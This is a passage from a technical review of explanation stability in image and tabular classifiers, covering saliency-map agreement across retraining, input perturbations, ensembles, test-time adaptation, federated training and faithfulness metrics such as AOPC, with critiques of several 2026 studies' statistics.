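The heads have opposite preferences, but both maps peak sharply at location 1 because both channels do. High stability here may reflect the frozen channels more than the ten training runs. LIME also runs the images through the same backbone each time, but it measures how the final score responds, so differences between heads might be easier to see.

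Training the whole network lets the channels change. *Agree to Disagree* compares the layers of networks trained on handwritten digits with different seeds. The final layers were very similar, but the convolutional layers, which a frozen backbone would have kept identical, were not. Re Depaolini and Hasson acknowledge that their scores measure the stability of the head, not of the architecture.

VGG19's correlations are not always as high as the 0.99 it reached with Grad-CAM. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, which compared networks for diagnosing the eye disease glaucoma, reports median correlations generally from 0 to 0.25 between VGG19 networks trained on different divisions of the data. That study used seven attribution methods and a different task, so the difference in results can't be attributed to freezing alone.

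### What ensembles can fix

An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, usually by averaging or voting. If the copies' maps differ because of chance, averaging should cancel much of the difference. Suppose the maps of two single copies correlate at r, and the differences between copies are independent. Two separate ensembles of n copies should then have averaged maps that correlate at

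n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

This is the general form of the formula used to calculate the reliability of the human ratings. If r is 0.25, ensembles of three copies reach 0.50 and ensembles of ten reach 0.77.

Black and colleagues found that the explanations of larger ensembles were more alike. They also used selective ensembles, in which each network votes and the ensemble abstains unless a statistical test shows that the winning class is clearly ahead of the runner-up. With ten networks and a significance level of 0.05, a vote of 9 to 1 passes (p = 0.02) but a vote of 8 to 2 does not (p = 0.11). With five networks, the ensemble always abstains, because even a unanimous vote gives p = 0.06.

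When selective ensembles had at least ten networks each, no two gave conflicting predictions on any test example. But ensembles of ten abstained on 29% of the German Credit applicants and about 3% to 6% of examples in the other datasets. Abstention removes the cases where the networks' predictions differ, but networks that all make the same prediction can still rely on different evidence.

Small ensembles may not help much. In *Agree to Disagree*, combining three DenseNet-121 networks raised the consistency score on chest X-rays only from 0.33 to 0.34. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary ensembles made explanations more alike but needed impractically many networks. They created extra members with little additional computation, either by adding small random changes to the weights of trained networks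 or by sampling networks along a path between two trained ones where the loss stays almost constant. Together, the two techniques improved the similarity of explanations by up to five times as much as an ordinary ensemble with the same number of trained networks. All their experiments used tables of financial data, so it's unclear how well this would work for saliency maps.

Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the predictions of all 60 of their networks. The ensemble's correlation with the authenticity ratings was 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the best single architecture in the same experiment. They made pixel-masking maps for the ensemble on only a small sample of images because each map took several hours. LIME was faster and predicted the ensemble's scores reasonably well, but its maps correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6 with the pixel-masking maps, so an ensemble's maps still depend on the choice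 of attribution method.

Averaging can't remove an error that the networks share. Twenty of the 60 networks were VGG copies, which had mostly learned to predict image quality, and the predictions of the other 40 also correlated with the quality ratings.

An averaged map can also misrepresent the individual networks. If five networks rely on the left lung and five on the right, the average highlights both lungs. This is a fair description of the ensemble, whose score depends on both lungs, but no single network uses both. Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of disagreement with every averaged map, such as how often each feature appears among the most important ones. In this example, each lung would be marked as important in five of the ten networks.

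## Disturbed images: stability when the model is fixed

The authenticity study kept the images and retrained the networks. Many stability tests instead keep one trained network, alter the image slightly and compare the maps before and after. This takes much less computation than retraining, and it resembles everyday use, where cameras shake and hospitals compress scans. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS), Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) ran such a test on about 70,000 images.

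### Five ways to disturb an image

The images come from ImageNet, COCO (everyday scenes with several objects) and CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures, enlarged sevenfold). FASS rotates each image by 15 degrees, shifts it sideways by 20 pixels, makes it 1.5 times brighter, adds random noise or compresses it as a JPEG.

Three of the four networks are convolutional: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny. The fourth, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and lets every patch use information from all the others.

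The attribution methods are Grad-CAM, LIME, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP. The last two score individual pixels. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a blank image to the real one, averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the change in the pixel's value. GradientSHAP is similar but samples points at random.

### What the filter removes

FASS compares two maps only if the network predicts the same class for both images, because a changed prediction should probably come with a changed map. The chest X-ray study has a filter for the same reason, but the FASS filter doesn't require the prediction to be correct.

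The supplement to the *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* gives the share of pairs that passed for each network. Averaged over the four networks, the shares are:

| Disturbance | ImageNet | COCO | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 71% | 76% | 20% |
| Rotation | 55% | 58% | 35% |
| Brightness | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 2% |
| JPEG compression | under 0.1% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Shift | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |

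The filter therefore removes almost everything for three of the five disturbances. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar blame black borders, saturated pixels and compression artefacts, and they advise caution with the affected scores. But the shares are suspiciously low. Two unrelated predictions spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes would match 0.1% of the time, or 1.25% of the time with the 80 classes used for COCO. A network's predictions for a photograph before and after brightening should match at least that often. The rate could be lower if the network assigned nearly all the brightened images to classes it had rarely predicted for the originals, but an error in the code seems more likely.

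The paper's summary numbers are also unreliable. It reports that 30.9% of pairs survive rotation on average, but the twelve percentages in the supplement average 49.3%. Counting the four ImageNet percentages as zero gives exactly 30.9%. The paper also reports that the smallest group of surviving pairs contains 553, but 0.1% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images is ten.

For COCO, the networks received a new final layer with 80 outputs, but the study did no fine-tuning on any of the datasets. If nobody trained that layer, its predictions are arbitrary, and the COCO scores measure the stability of explanations for meaningless labels.

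Even when the filter keeps many pairs, it can leave each network with different images. After rotation, it keeps 88% of the COCO pairs for ResNet-50 but 45% for ViT-B/16, and the smaller group may consist of easier images. Elangovan and Ting avoided this by keeping only images that passed the filter for all their networks.

### The composite score

For each surviving pair, FASS averages three measures of similarity:

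FASS = (SSIM + (ρ + 1)/2 + J) / 3

Here ρ is the Spearman correlation and J is the top-k Jaccard score, with k = 100. These are the results on ImageNet:

| Method | SSIM | Rescaled Spearman | Top-100 Jaccard | FASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

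The rescaling makes weak correlations look stronger, because two unrelated maps score 0.5. The 0.603 for Integrated Gradients corresponds to a Spearman correlation of only 0.21. The paper calls such values moderate and says the order of importance is preserved, which overstates the agreement between the maps.

Grad-CAM ranks first on every component, but LIME is last on SSIM, third on Spearman and second on Jaccard, as it is on Jaccard for the other two datasets. The Jaccard ranks may not mean much, because Jaccard compares only the top 100 of a map's 150,528 values (three colour channels for each pixel). With about 100 patches per image, a typical LIME patch has about 1,500 tied values, so tie-breaking largely determines which ones make the top 100. Grad-CAM has one value per pixel, presumably repeated for each channel. Its top 100 would then cover about 33 pixels around the peak, roughly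 a 6 by 6 square, which is much smaller than one cell of its original grid (32 pixels wide in the convolutional networks).

The composite scores in the paper differ from those in the supplement. Grad-CAM's average on ImageNet, for example, is 0.722 in the paper and 0.811 in the supplement. The overall means on Gajjar's web page for the *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, such as 0.718 for Grad-CAM, agree with the supplement. The paper also states that the four methods rank in the same order on every dataset, but in the supplement LIME scores higher than GradientSHAP on COCO (0.470 to 0.458). This is only because the average includes the disturbances that left almost no pairs.

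### A moved image needs a moved map

Suppose a map highlights a square 30 pixels wide on a dog's head. If we shift the image 20 pixels to the right, the highlight should move with the dog. The two highlights then share a strip 10 pixels wide out of a combined width of 50, so comparing the maps pixel by pixel gives an IoU of 0.2 even though the network relies on the same evidence.

We can correct for this by shifting the second map back by 20 pixels before comparing the two, and ignoring the edge strip that appears in only one image. For a 15-degree rotation, we would turn the second map back and ignore the missing corners.

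Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar note that rotations and shifts break the alignment between maps, but they don't describe realigning them. They report a mean score of 0.497 for rotations and shifts and 0.557 for brightness and noise, and conclude that tests with noise alone overestimate stability. This doesn't follow if the maps weren't realigned, because even a map that followed the object perfectly would score lower.

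The missing step probably affects some methods more than others. A 15-degree rotation moves a point by about a quarter of its distance from the centre, or 13 pixels for a point 50 pixels away. That is less than half the width of a cell in a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid, but it is large for a map that scores single pixels.

### Which rankings hold

Noise and rotation are the only disturbances with enough pairs to compare. The next table averages the supplement's scores over the four networks.

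| Method | ImageNet, rotation / noise | COCO, rotation / noise | CIFAR-10, rotation / noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.76 / 0.88 | 0.69 / 0.84 | 0.52 / 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.64 | 0.44 / 0.42 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.46 / 0.57 | 0.44 / 0.42 |
| LIME | 0.39 / 0.50 | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.28 / 0.28 |

Grad-CAM ranks first and LIME last for every network on every dataset, under both disturbances. This is the most consistent result in the study, although Grad-CAM's coarse, smooth maps would be expected to score well. The paper's claim that rotation is worse than noise for all methods and datasets is wrong, since both pixel-level methods scored slightly lower under noise on CIFAR-10.

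The order of the networks is less consistent. These are the scores under noise on ImageNet:

| Network | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.915 | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.490 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.897 | 0.613 | 0.568 | 0.470 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.877 | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.470 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.822 | 0.768 | 0.626 | 0.570 |

ViT-B/16 is the most stable network under three methods and the least stable under Grad-CAM. At least 70% of the pairs passed the filter for each network, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain a reversal this large. Grid size might explain it, because ViT-B/16 has 14 by 14 patches, which make its Grad-CAM maps finer than those of the other networks. The reversal did not recur on COCO, where ViT-B/16 was also the most stable network under Grad-CAM with noise.

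Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that the choice of method matters more than the choice of network, which is true of their averages but not of every case. With noise on ImageNet, changing from Integrated Gradients to Grad-CAM raises ViT-B/16's score by 0.054, while scores under Integrated Gradients differ by up to 0.155 between networks.

### Maps that never move

A filter that discards pairs with changed predictions can't penalise a map that stays the same whatever the network predicts. Sarkar and colleagues addressed this by using the discarded pairs. They tested six relatives of Grad-CAM on four networks and five datasets, and defined robustness as the product of two quantities.

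Consistency is the median rank-biased overlap of the two maps when the prediction stays the same. Responsiveness is an AUC that measures how well the overlap distinguishes changed predictions from unchanged ones. It is 0.5 if the overlap is uninformative.

Under slight noise on ImageNet, EigenCAM's maps for ResNet50 scored 0.650, compared with 0.435 for Grad-CAM++. EigenCAM finds the main pattern in the activations without considering the predicted class. Under medium noise, EigenCAM fell to 0.215, fifth of the six methods, while Grad-CAM++ ranked first with 0.419. Sarkar and colleagues explain that slight noise rarely changes the prediction, so the score depends mostly on consistency.

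The level of noise can therefore reverse a ranking, at least by this measure. However, the published scores for medium and high noise are identical for every method and every type of noise, which leaves only two levels to compare. EigenCAM's fall is also hard to explain. If its responsiveness was no worse than chance, its score of 0.215 implies a consistency of at most 0.43, yet the study describes its maps as almost unchanged by noise.

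The formula doesn't fully solve the original problem either. A map that never changed would have a consistency of 1 and a responsiveness of 0.5, so it would score 0.5, higher than any method's score under medium noise. Replacing the AUC with 2·AUC − 1 would fix this, because such a map would then score 0.

### Natural and deliberate damage to medical images

Medical images offer a more realistic test. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) used photographs of skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. They fine-tuned four convolutional networks and four transformers on each dataset, reaching accuracies between 91% and 95%.

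They created natural disturbances by lowering the contrast, compressing the image or adding speckle noise. They also attacked the maps by finding the most important pixels in the original map, then adjusting the image over 100 steps to make those pixels less important. The attack changes no pixel by more than 2/255 of the brightness range and keeps only versions for which the prediction stays the same.

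The kind of damage determined which method looked more stable. For ResNet50 on skin lesions, Grad-CAM++ maps had an SSIM of 0.95 when the images lost contrast, compared with 0.62 for SmoothGrad. Under attack, SmoothGrad stayed at 0.62 but Grad-CAM++ fell to 0.53.

The choice of measure had an even larger effect on the order of the networks. Repetto and colleagues also used the straight-line (ℓ2) distance between maps and a new measure, spatial agreement, which blurs both maps slightly and compares how they distribute importance over the image. These are the SmoothGrad results for skin lesions under attack:

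| Network | Spatial agreement (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | ℓ2 distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 9.49 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 7.73 |
| VGG16 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 5.24 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.60 | 0.81 | 5.10 |

Spatial agreement and ℓ2 distance give exactly opposite rankings, much as correlation and IoU did for the chest X-ray networks. Neither ranking is clearly right. The ℓ2 distance favours maps with few bright pixels, because two nearly empty maps can't be far apart. Spatial agreement is meant to credit highlights that are close together, but it blurs over only 3 by 3 pixels, so two single-pixel highlights five pixels apart would still score 0.

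The study describes no filter for natural disturbances, which matters most for compression and speckle. Compression lowered ResNet50's accuracy on skin lesions from 91% to 77%, so at least 14% of its predictions changed. Those changes may account for some of the movement in the maps. ResNet50 must also have classified at least 68% of the images correctly both times, so the near-total loss of compressed pairs in FASS seems even stranger, although the two studies used different images and compression settings.

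### Should a map follow the model's internal state?

FASS counts any change in the map as a fault of the explanation if the prediction stays the same. But suppose a network detects pneumonia from a shadow in the left lung, and noise hides that shadow, so the network relies on one in the right lung instead. An accurate map should move to the right lung, but its FASS score would fall as a result.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* that explanations should vary when the model's behaviour does. In their example, a small network assigns slightly altered copies of a point to the same class as the original, but its internal activations for some of them resemble those for the other class.

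Their solution is to divide the change in the explanation by the change in something else. With e for the explanation, L for the activations of an internal layer and a prime for the altered input, relative representation stability is

RRS = max ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / ‖(L − L′)/L‖

The maximum is over altered inputs that keep the same predicted class, so filtering by predicted class is older than FASS. Relative input stability divides by the proportional change in the input, and relative output stability divides by the change in the raw class scores. A small constant replaces the denominator if it is too close to zero. Despite the name, a higher value means less stability.

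Suppose noise changes the input by 1%, the activations by 40% and the explanation by 20%. The relative input stability is 20, which suggests a fragile explanation. The relative representation stability is only 0.5, because the explanation changed half as much as the activations.

This makes the comparison fairer, but it can hide instability. The activations might change mainly in channels that later layers ignore, and the large denominator would then make an unjustified change in the explanation look small. Dividing by the change in the output has the opposite problem. In the pneumonia example, the class score might stay the same while the network switched from using one lung to using the other, so a correct change in the map would look like severe instability.

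The formula is also hard to apply to saliency maps because it divides the change at each location by the original score there. This is impossible where the score is zero, and the ReLU in Grad-CAM often produces zeros. Agarwal and colleagues tested their measures only on tabular data about loans, bail and income. SmoothGrad was the most stable method relative to the internal state and the output.

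### What input tests reveal about retraining

High input stability doesn't imply stability under retraining. If two separately trained copies of a network rely on opposite lungs and noise changes neither map, both have perfect input stability even though their maps don't overlap. SmoothGrad's averaging reduces the effect of input noise, but all the gradients it averages come from one network.

Low input stability doesn't establish that maps will differ between retrained copies of a model either, because studies of retraining usually compare maps of the same undisturbed image. Each copy's map might change erratically when noise is added, yet all the copies might give nearly the same map without it.

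Repeating the attribution method on the same network and image is more informative. If two LIME runs on one network correlate at 0.8, random sampling alone limits how similar the maps of retrained copies can look. Even if the copies' underlying maps correlated at 0.9, single runs would correlate at only about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. For SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the input features, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates differences that come from training and selecting the model from those that come from randomness in the explanation procedure.

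Relative representation stability is hard to use for the same separation between retrained copies because it subtracts one set of activations from another. This makes sense within a single network, but in two separately trained networks the same channel may respond to entirely different patterns. Unless the copies share a frozen backbone, the difference between their activations has no clear meaning.

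## Near-perfect AUC with explanations that move, scatter or vanish

Researchers often report a high AUC to show that several networks are equally good before comparing the networks' maps, but AUC measures only how well a network's scores rank positive cases above negative ones. Three 2026 studies, on tissue slides, faked videos and malnutrition, describe explanations that changed or disappeared even though a model's predictions looked as good as before.

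### What AUC leaves out

AUC doesn't show which evidence a model uses, because it evaluates only the model's scores. *ROC Curves and AUC* explains that only the order of the scores matters, not their size. Scores of 0.53 and 0.52 for two sick patients and 0.51 and 0.50 for two healthy ones give a perfect AUC, although they barely separate the two groups.

Large differences in error rate also look small when AUC is close to 1. In the chest X-ray study, DenseNet201 finished with an AUC of 0.995, and ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3 both finished with 0.998. This means that DenseNet201 put about 0.5% of pairs in the wrong order and the other two about 0.2%. DenseNet201 had an accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 97.3% for the other two, so it misclassified about 215 of the 3,354 test images, while each of the others misclassified about 91. Elangovan and Ting describe the three networks as equivalent in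 predictive performance, but DenseNet201, the one they recommend, made more than twice as many mistakes as either alternative.

A high AUC can be especially misleading for a rare class. The X-ray test set has 141 images of tuberculosis and 3,213 of other classes. If the AUC for tuberculosis were 0.995, the average tuberculosis image would still rank below about 16 of the other images.

### Pathology models that adapt during use

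A network trained on tissue slides from one hospital may do worse at another that uses different stains and scanners. Test-time adaptation adjusts the network to the new images while it is in use, without labels. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 adaptation methods and a baseline with no adaptation. The 2,958 runs used five networks and two collections of slides, one for detecting tumours in lymph nodes and one with nine types of bowel tissue.

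For each run, they compared the maps from before and after adaptation, mainly with Integrated Gradients. Their explanation stability index averages six measures:

ESI = [SSIM + cosine + (ρ + 1)/2 + IoU + (1 − KL) + (1 − EMD)] / 6

Cosine is the cosine similarity of the two maps, treated as lists of numbers. ρ is the Spearman correlation, and IoU uses the top 20% of each map. KL is a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the maps distribute importance, and EMD is the earth mover's distance. Both are scaled from 0 to 1. The index is 1 if the map has not changed.

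However, unrelated maps score well above 0. Two maps of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, a rescaled Spearman correlation of 0.5 and an IoU of 0.11. Their index would be between 0.23 and 0.56, depending on how the last two terms are scaled.

These are the results for seven of the methods:

| Method | Average change in AUC | ESI, all networks | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B3 | Mean of the other three |
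|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | +0.001 | 0.934 | 0.893 | 0.834 | 1.000 |
| COME | +0.001 | 0.928 | 0.897 | 0.807 | 1.000 |
| SoTTA | 0.000 | 0.928 | 0.897 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| CoTTA | +0.001 | 0.900 | 0.839 | 0.776 | 0.987 |
| Tent | +0.001 | 0.849 | 0.895 | 0.482 | 1.000 |
| BN-Adapt | −0.016 | 0.786 | 0.633 | 0.479 | 1.000 |
| T3A | −0.134 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The maps of the two convolutional networks moved noticeably, while those of the three transformers (Swin-T, ViT-B/16 and Phikon-v2) hardly moved, so no network showed the small change that an index of 0.93 suggests. Tent, which adjusts the normalisation layers to make predictions more confident, barely changed the average AUC, but its index for EfficientNet-B3 was 0.482, within the range for unrelated random maps.

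The transformers' maps may have stayed the same because adaptation left most of the network unchanged. Bahumanya and colleagues let it change only the last normalisation layers and the final classifier of the transformers, while in the convolutional networks it could affect normalisation throughout. The results therefore don't show that transformers have more stable explanations.

The results for AUC are also less detailed than those for the maps. The study reports only changes in AUC, not the values before and after, so these models may never have been near-perfect. The changes are averages over all five networks, so a gain for ResNet-50 under Tent could hide a loss for EfficientNet-B3.

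More adaptation moved the maps further. The index was 0.890 with 1 step of Tent per batch, 0.883 with 2, 0.875 with 4 and 0.864 with 8. Bahumanya and colleagues add that some movement may be appropriate when the new slides differ in stain or tissue preparation.

They also checked whether the ranking of the adaptation methods depended on the attribution method. The Integrated Gradients ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.56 with the Grad-CAM ranking and 0.59 with the Grad-CAM++ ranking, and they took this as evidence that the ranking is robust. But four of the 17 entries, including the baseline, had an index of 1.000. If these four tie for first under every attribution method, the expected correlation is about 0.55 even when the other 13 are ranked randomly. The check therefore provides almost no evidence that attribution methods agree on which forms of adaptation disturb the maps most.

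### Why T3A's maps appeared not to change

T3A lowered AUC by far more than any other method, but its index was 1.000 for all five networks. Iwasawa and Matsuo, in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization*, explain how it works. T3A freezes the whole network except the last layer, which has one list of weights for each class. It then takes these steps:

1. Run the new images through the network and record their features, the numbers that reach the last layer.
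2. Group the features by the class that the original network predicts.
3. Drop the least confident predictions from each group.
4. Replace each class's weights with the average features of its group.

This can help when most predictions are right. In the designers' own tests on everyday images, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet50 by an average of 1.5 percentage points. But a confident wrong prediction passes the third step and adds the features of one class to the average for another. This may have happened with the tissue slides.

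Bahumanya and colleagues attribute the unchanged maps to the frozen backbone. This explanation is incomplete because a frozen backbone fixes the activations but not the gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to the last features is that class's weight vector, which T3A replaces. If the new weights favour a feature on the left of an image, the map should shift to the left. An index of 1.000 for every network suggests that the code used the original last layer for both maps. In that case, the second map doesn't explain the adapted model's predictions. Recomputing it with the new weights would confirm this or rule it out.

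LAME also has an index of 1.000, but it leaves the network unchanged and adjusts each prediction to be more like the predictions for similar images. The network's maps should therefore stay the same, but they explain only the network's output, not the later adjustment.

LAME and T3A also had a calibration problem that neither AUC nor the maps revealed. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. In 54 runs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by more than 0.05 while AUC changed by less than 0.02, and 51 of these runs used LAME or T3A.

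### Deepfake detectors trained on separate data

Federated learning lets several organisations train one model without sharing their data. Each organisation trains a copy on its own data and sends only the copy's parameters to a server, which averages them and sends the result back for the next round. In *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, Shahid and Mehboob (2026) tested whether federated training affects the Grad-CAM maps of EfficientNet-B4 networks that detect deepfakes (videos with faked faces).

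Shahid and Mehboob trained one network centrally on all the data and four others on data divided among five simulated organisations. A parameter α controls the division, and lower values make it more uneven. They describe α = 1 as nearly even, but at that setting the organisation with the most images of a given class has 46% of them on average, compared with 20% in an even split.

| Training | Accuracy | IoU with the central model's maps | AOPC |
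|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 97.31% | | 0.069 |
| Federated, α = 1.0 | 96.68% | 0.513 | 0.166 |
| Federated, α = 0.5 | 95.31% | 0.547 | 0.108 |
| Federated, α = 0.3 | 94.43% | 0.534 | 0.049 |
| Federated, α = 0.1 | 78.42% | 0.132 | −0.010 |

The central model had an AUC of 0.9947. The federated model with α = 1 was only 0.63 percentage points less accurate, but the IoU of the two models' maps was 0.513. The masks cover the top 20% of each map, so they shared about 68% of their area. At α = 0.1, they shared 23%, barely more than the 20% expected by chance (an IoU of 0.111).

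Federated training may not have caused the maps to move in the first three cases. Shahid and Mehboob trained the central model only once, so they didn't measure how much its maps would change with a different seed. In the authenticity study, retrained copies of the related EfficientNetB3 had a Grad-CAM IoU of only 0.46 at the top 5%, even with a frozen backbone. The federated models' IoU also didn't fall steadily as the data became more uneven. It was slightly higher at α = 0.5 and 0.3 than at α = 1.

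The collapse at α = 0.1 is too large to explain this way, but accuracy collapsed too. Five of every six clips in the collection are fake, so a model that labelled every image fake would be right about 83% of the time if every clip supplied the same number of images. The model's accuracy was 78%, which suggests that it learned very little. Training it for 30 rounds instead of 10 raised the IoU only from 0.127 to 0.132.

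The central model's high AUC may be inflated. Shahid and Mehboob cut about 80,000 face images from 6,000 clips and split them at random rather than by clip, so each test image has, on average, about nine images from the same clip in the training set. A network could therefore achieve a high AUC by recognising the clip instead of the forgery.

### The masking test

The last column of the table gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is meant to measure faithfulness, or how closely a map reflects what drives the model's output. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They replaced small squares of an image with random pixels, starting with the square the map ranked highest, and recorded how far the class score fell after each step.

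Shahid and Mehboob use ten larger steps and fill the masked pixels with the image's average colour. With f₀ for the detector's probability that the original image is fake, and fₖ for the probability after masking the top k × 10% of the pixels, the formula is

AOPC = (1/10) · Σₖ (f₀ − fₖ), for k from 1 to 10

Suppose a detector is 95% sure that an image is fake, entirely because of the mouth, and only 15% sure when the mouth is masked. If the map ranks the mouth in the top 10%, the drop is 0.80 at every step and the AOPC is 0.80. If the map ranks the mouth last, the drop appears only at the tenth step and the AOPC is 0.08.

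By this measure, the federated models with α = 1 and α = 0.5 had more faithful maps than the central model. Shahid and Mehboob don't claim to have established why, but they suggest two possible reasons. Averaging the five copies may work like an ensemble and remove features that only one copy relies on, or the central model may use a mixture of sound and accidental features.

The difference could also have nothing to do with the maps. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the score depends on how many features a model uses, even when the explanation is perfect. Consider two linear models with four features, all present in the input. In the first, the features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the score. In the second, they contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Removing the features in the correct order gives these results:

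| | Drop after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Second model | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

No explanation of the first model could score higher than 0.75. Edin and colleagues found that the highest attainable score averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another on the same data. Their solution is to find the lowest and highest scores that any order of removal could produce for a given model and input, then rescale:

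normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both linear models then score 1. Edin and colleagues tested this only on text, where the rescaling changed which models appeared most faithful.

The deepfake study also measures the probability of "fake" for real faces, which is a problem because two detectors with identical maps could then have AOPC scores a full point apart. Suppose both detectors are always right and certain about unmasked images, and there are five fake images for every real one. If the first treats any masked face as real, each fake image contributes 1 and each real one 0, so its AOPC is 0.83. If the second treats any masked face as fake, each fake image contributes 0 and each real one −1, so its AOPC is −0.17.

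This also casts doubt on Shahid and Mehboob's conclusion, based on the negative score at α = 0.1, that the maps are on average actively misleading. We would expect a score of −0.010, with a standard deviation of only 0.056 across images, from a detector whose output hardly changes whatever is masked. Comparing each map with a random order of removal, as Samek and colleagues did, would have helped to separate the effect of the map from the effect of masking itself.

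Some of the study's claims are also too strong. Shahid and Mehboob report a perfect rank correlation between α and the change in AOPC, with p < 0.001. With only four values, any particular order occurs by chance one time in 24, so p can't be below 0.04. Their conclusion also counts α = 0.3 among the settings that match or exceed the central model, although AOPC was lower at that setting.

Masking can give conflicting answers even for a single model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that two common tests can select opposite explanations of the same prediction. The first test checks whether removing the highlighted features lowers the score, and the second checks whether keeping only those features preserves it, as each should if the explanation is good.

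Suppose an X-ray model adds 0.9 to its score if it finds a shadow in either lung, and 0.1 if it finds a metal token. An image with shadows in both lungs and a token scores 1. Explanation A highlights the left lung and explanation B highlights the token. One test removes the highlighted region and measures how far the score falls. Removing the left lung changes nothing, because the shadow in the right lung is enough, while removing the token lowers the score by 0.1, so B does better. Another test keeps only the highlighted region and measures the score that remains. A does better on this test, because the left lung alone scores 0.9 and the token alone scores 0.1. Shanklin and colleagues argue that choosing between such tests means choosing what an explanation is supposed to show, and that researchers have to justify that choice for each use.

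### Food security and importances of zero

Explanations can also vanish. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) trained models to sort records from the regions of Madagascar into four levels of chronic malnutrition, using 83 features such as rainfall, rice production and market prices. One model, XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, had an AUC of 0.992 on the test records. But for some records that it classified with near certainty, TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, gave all 83 features an importance of exactly zero.

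The zeros caused a problem for the stability score, which compares a record's feature importances before and after noise is added. The score divides each list of importances by its total, which is impossible when the total is zero, so Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny constant to every value. Two all-zero explanations then give every feature equal importance and count as perfectly stable. XGBoost with SHAP received a stability score of 0.978, the highest in the study.

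They blame overconfidence, which overfitting can cause. A model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training records that don't apply to new ones. XGBoost trained for 200 rounds on only 208 records, with trees up to six levels deep, so it could push its probabilities very close to 0 or 1. A second version with shallower trees and a lower learning rate had an AUC of 0.997, and its published scores are not marked as needing the added constant. This suggests the zeros disappeared, which would support the explanation.

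Overconfidence can erase a gradient-based map. When a model turns a raw score into a probability p with the usual S-shaped function, the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the raw score. The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.1 when p is 0.88 and 0.00005 when p is 0.99995. At a raw score of 20, single-precision arithmetic rounds p to 1 and the factor to 0. The map is then empty, even if the raw score depends strongly on the image. This is called saturation, and computing the map from the raw score avoids it.

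However, TreeSHAP doesn't use gradients. SHAP values are defined so that they add up to the difference between the model's output for a record and its average output. If a model is almost certain that one region is in the "Critical" class, and most regions are not, that difference is large and the values can't all be zero. The code may have explained the output for a different class, such as "Acceptable". That class has only three records, so its probability is probably near zero for almost every region, which would leave SHAP almost nothing to divide among the features. Ralinirina and colleagues call the zeros a genuine finding and not a bug, but it would be sensible to check first which class the values refer to.

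Their measure of faithfulness has a clearer fault. They replace the most important features with average values and calculate

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(masked x)| / |f(x)|

leaving out another tiny constant in the denominator. If masking lowers a prediction from 0.90 to 0.09, the fidelity is 0.10. If masking lowers it only to 0.89, the fidelity is 0.99. The formula therefore rewards explanations that highlight unimportant features, although the study interprets a high score as a sign of a good explanation. The neural network's LIME explanations scored 0.984 with three features masked, which means that those features had almost no effect on the predictions.

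XGBoost's fidelity was about 0.620 whether the audit masked 3 features or 82. Ralinirina and colleagues regard this as another sign of overconfidence. But they note when introducing the formula that an overconfident model should score close to 1, because masking barely changes its output. The score would also stay constant if XGBoost relied on very few features and both SHAP and LIME found them, since masking the rest would make no difference.

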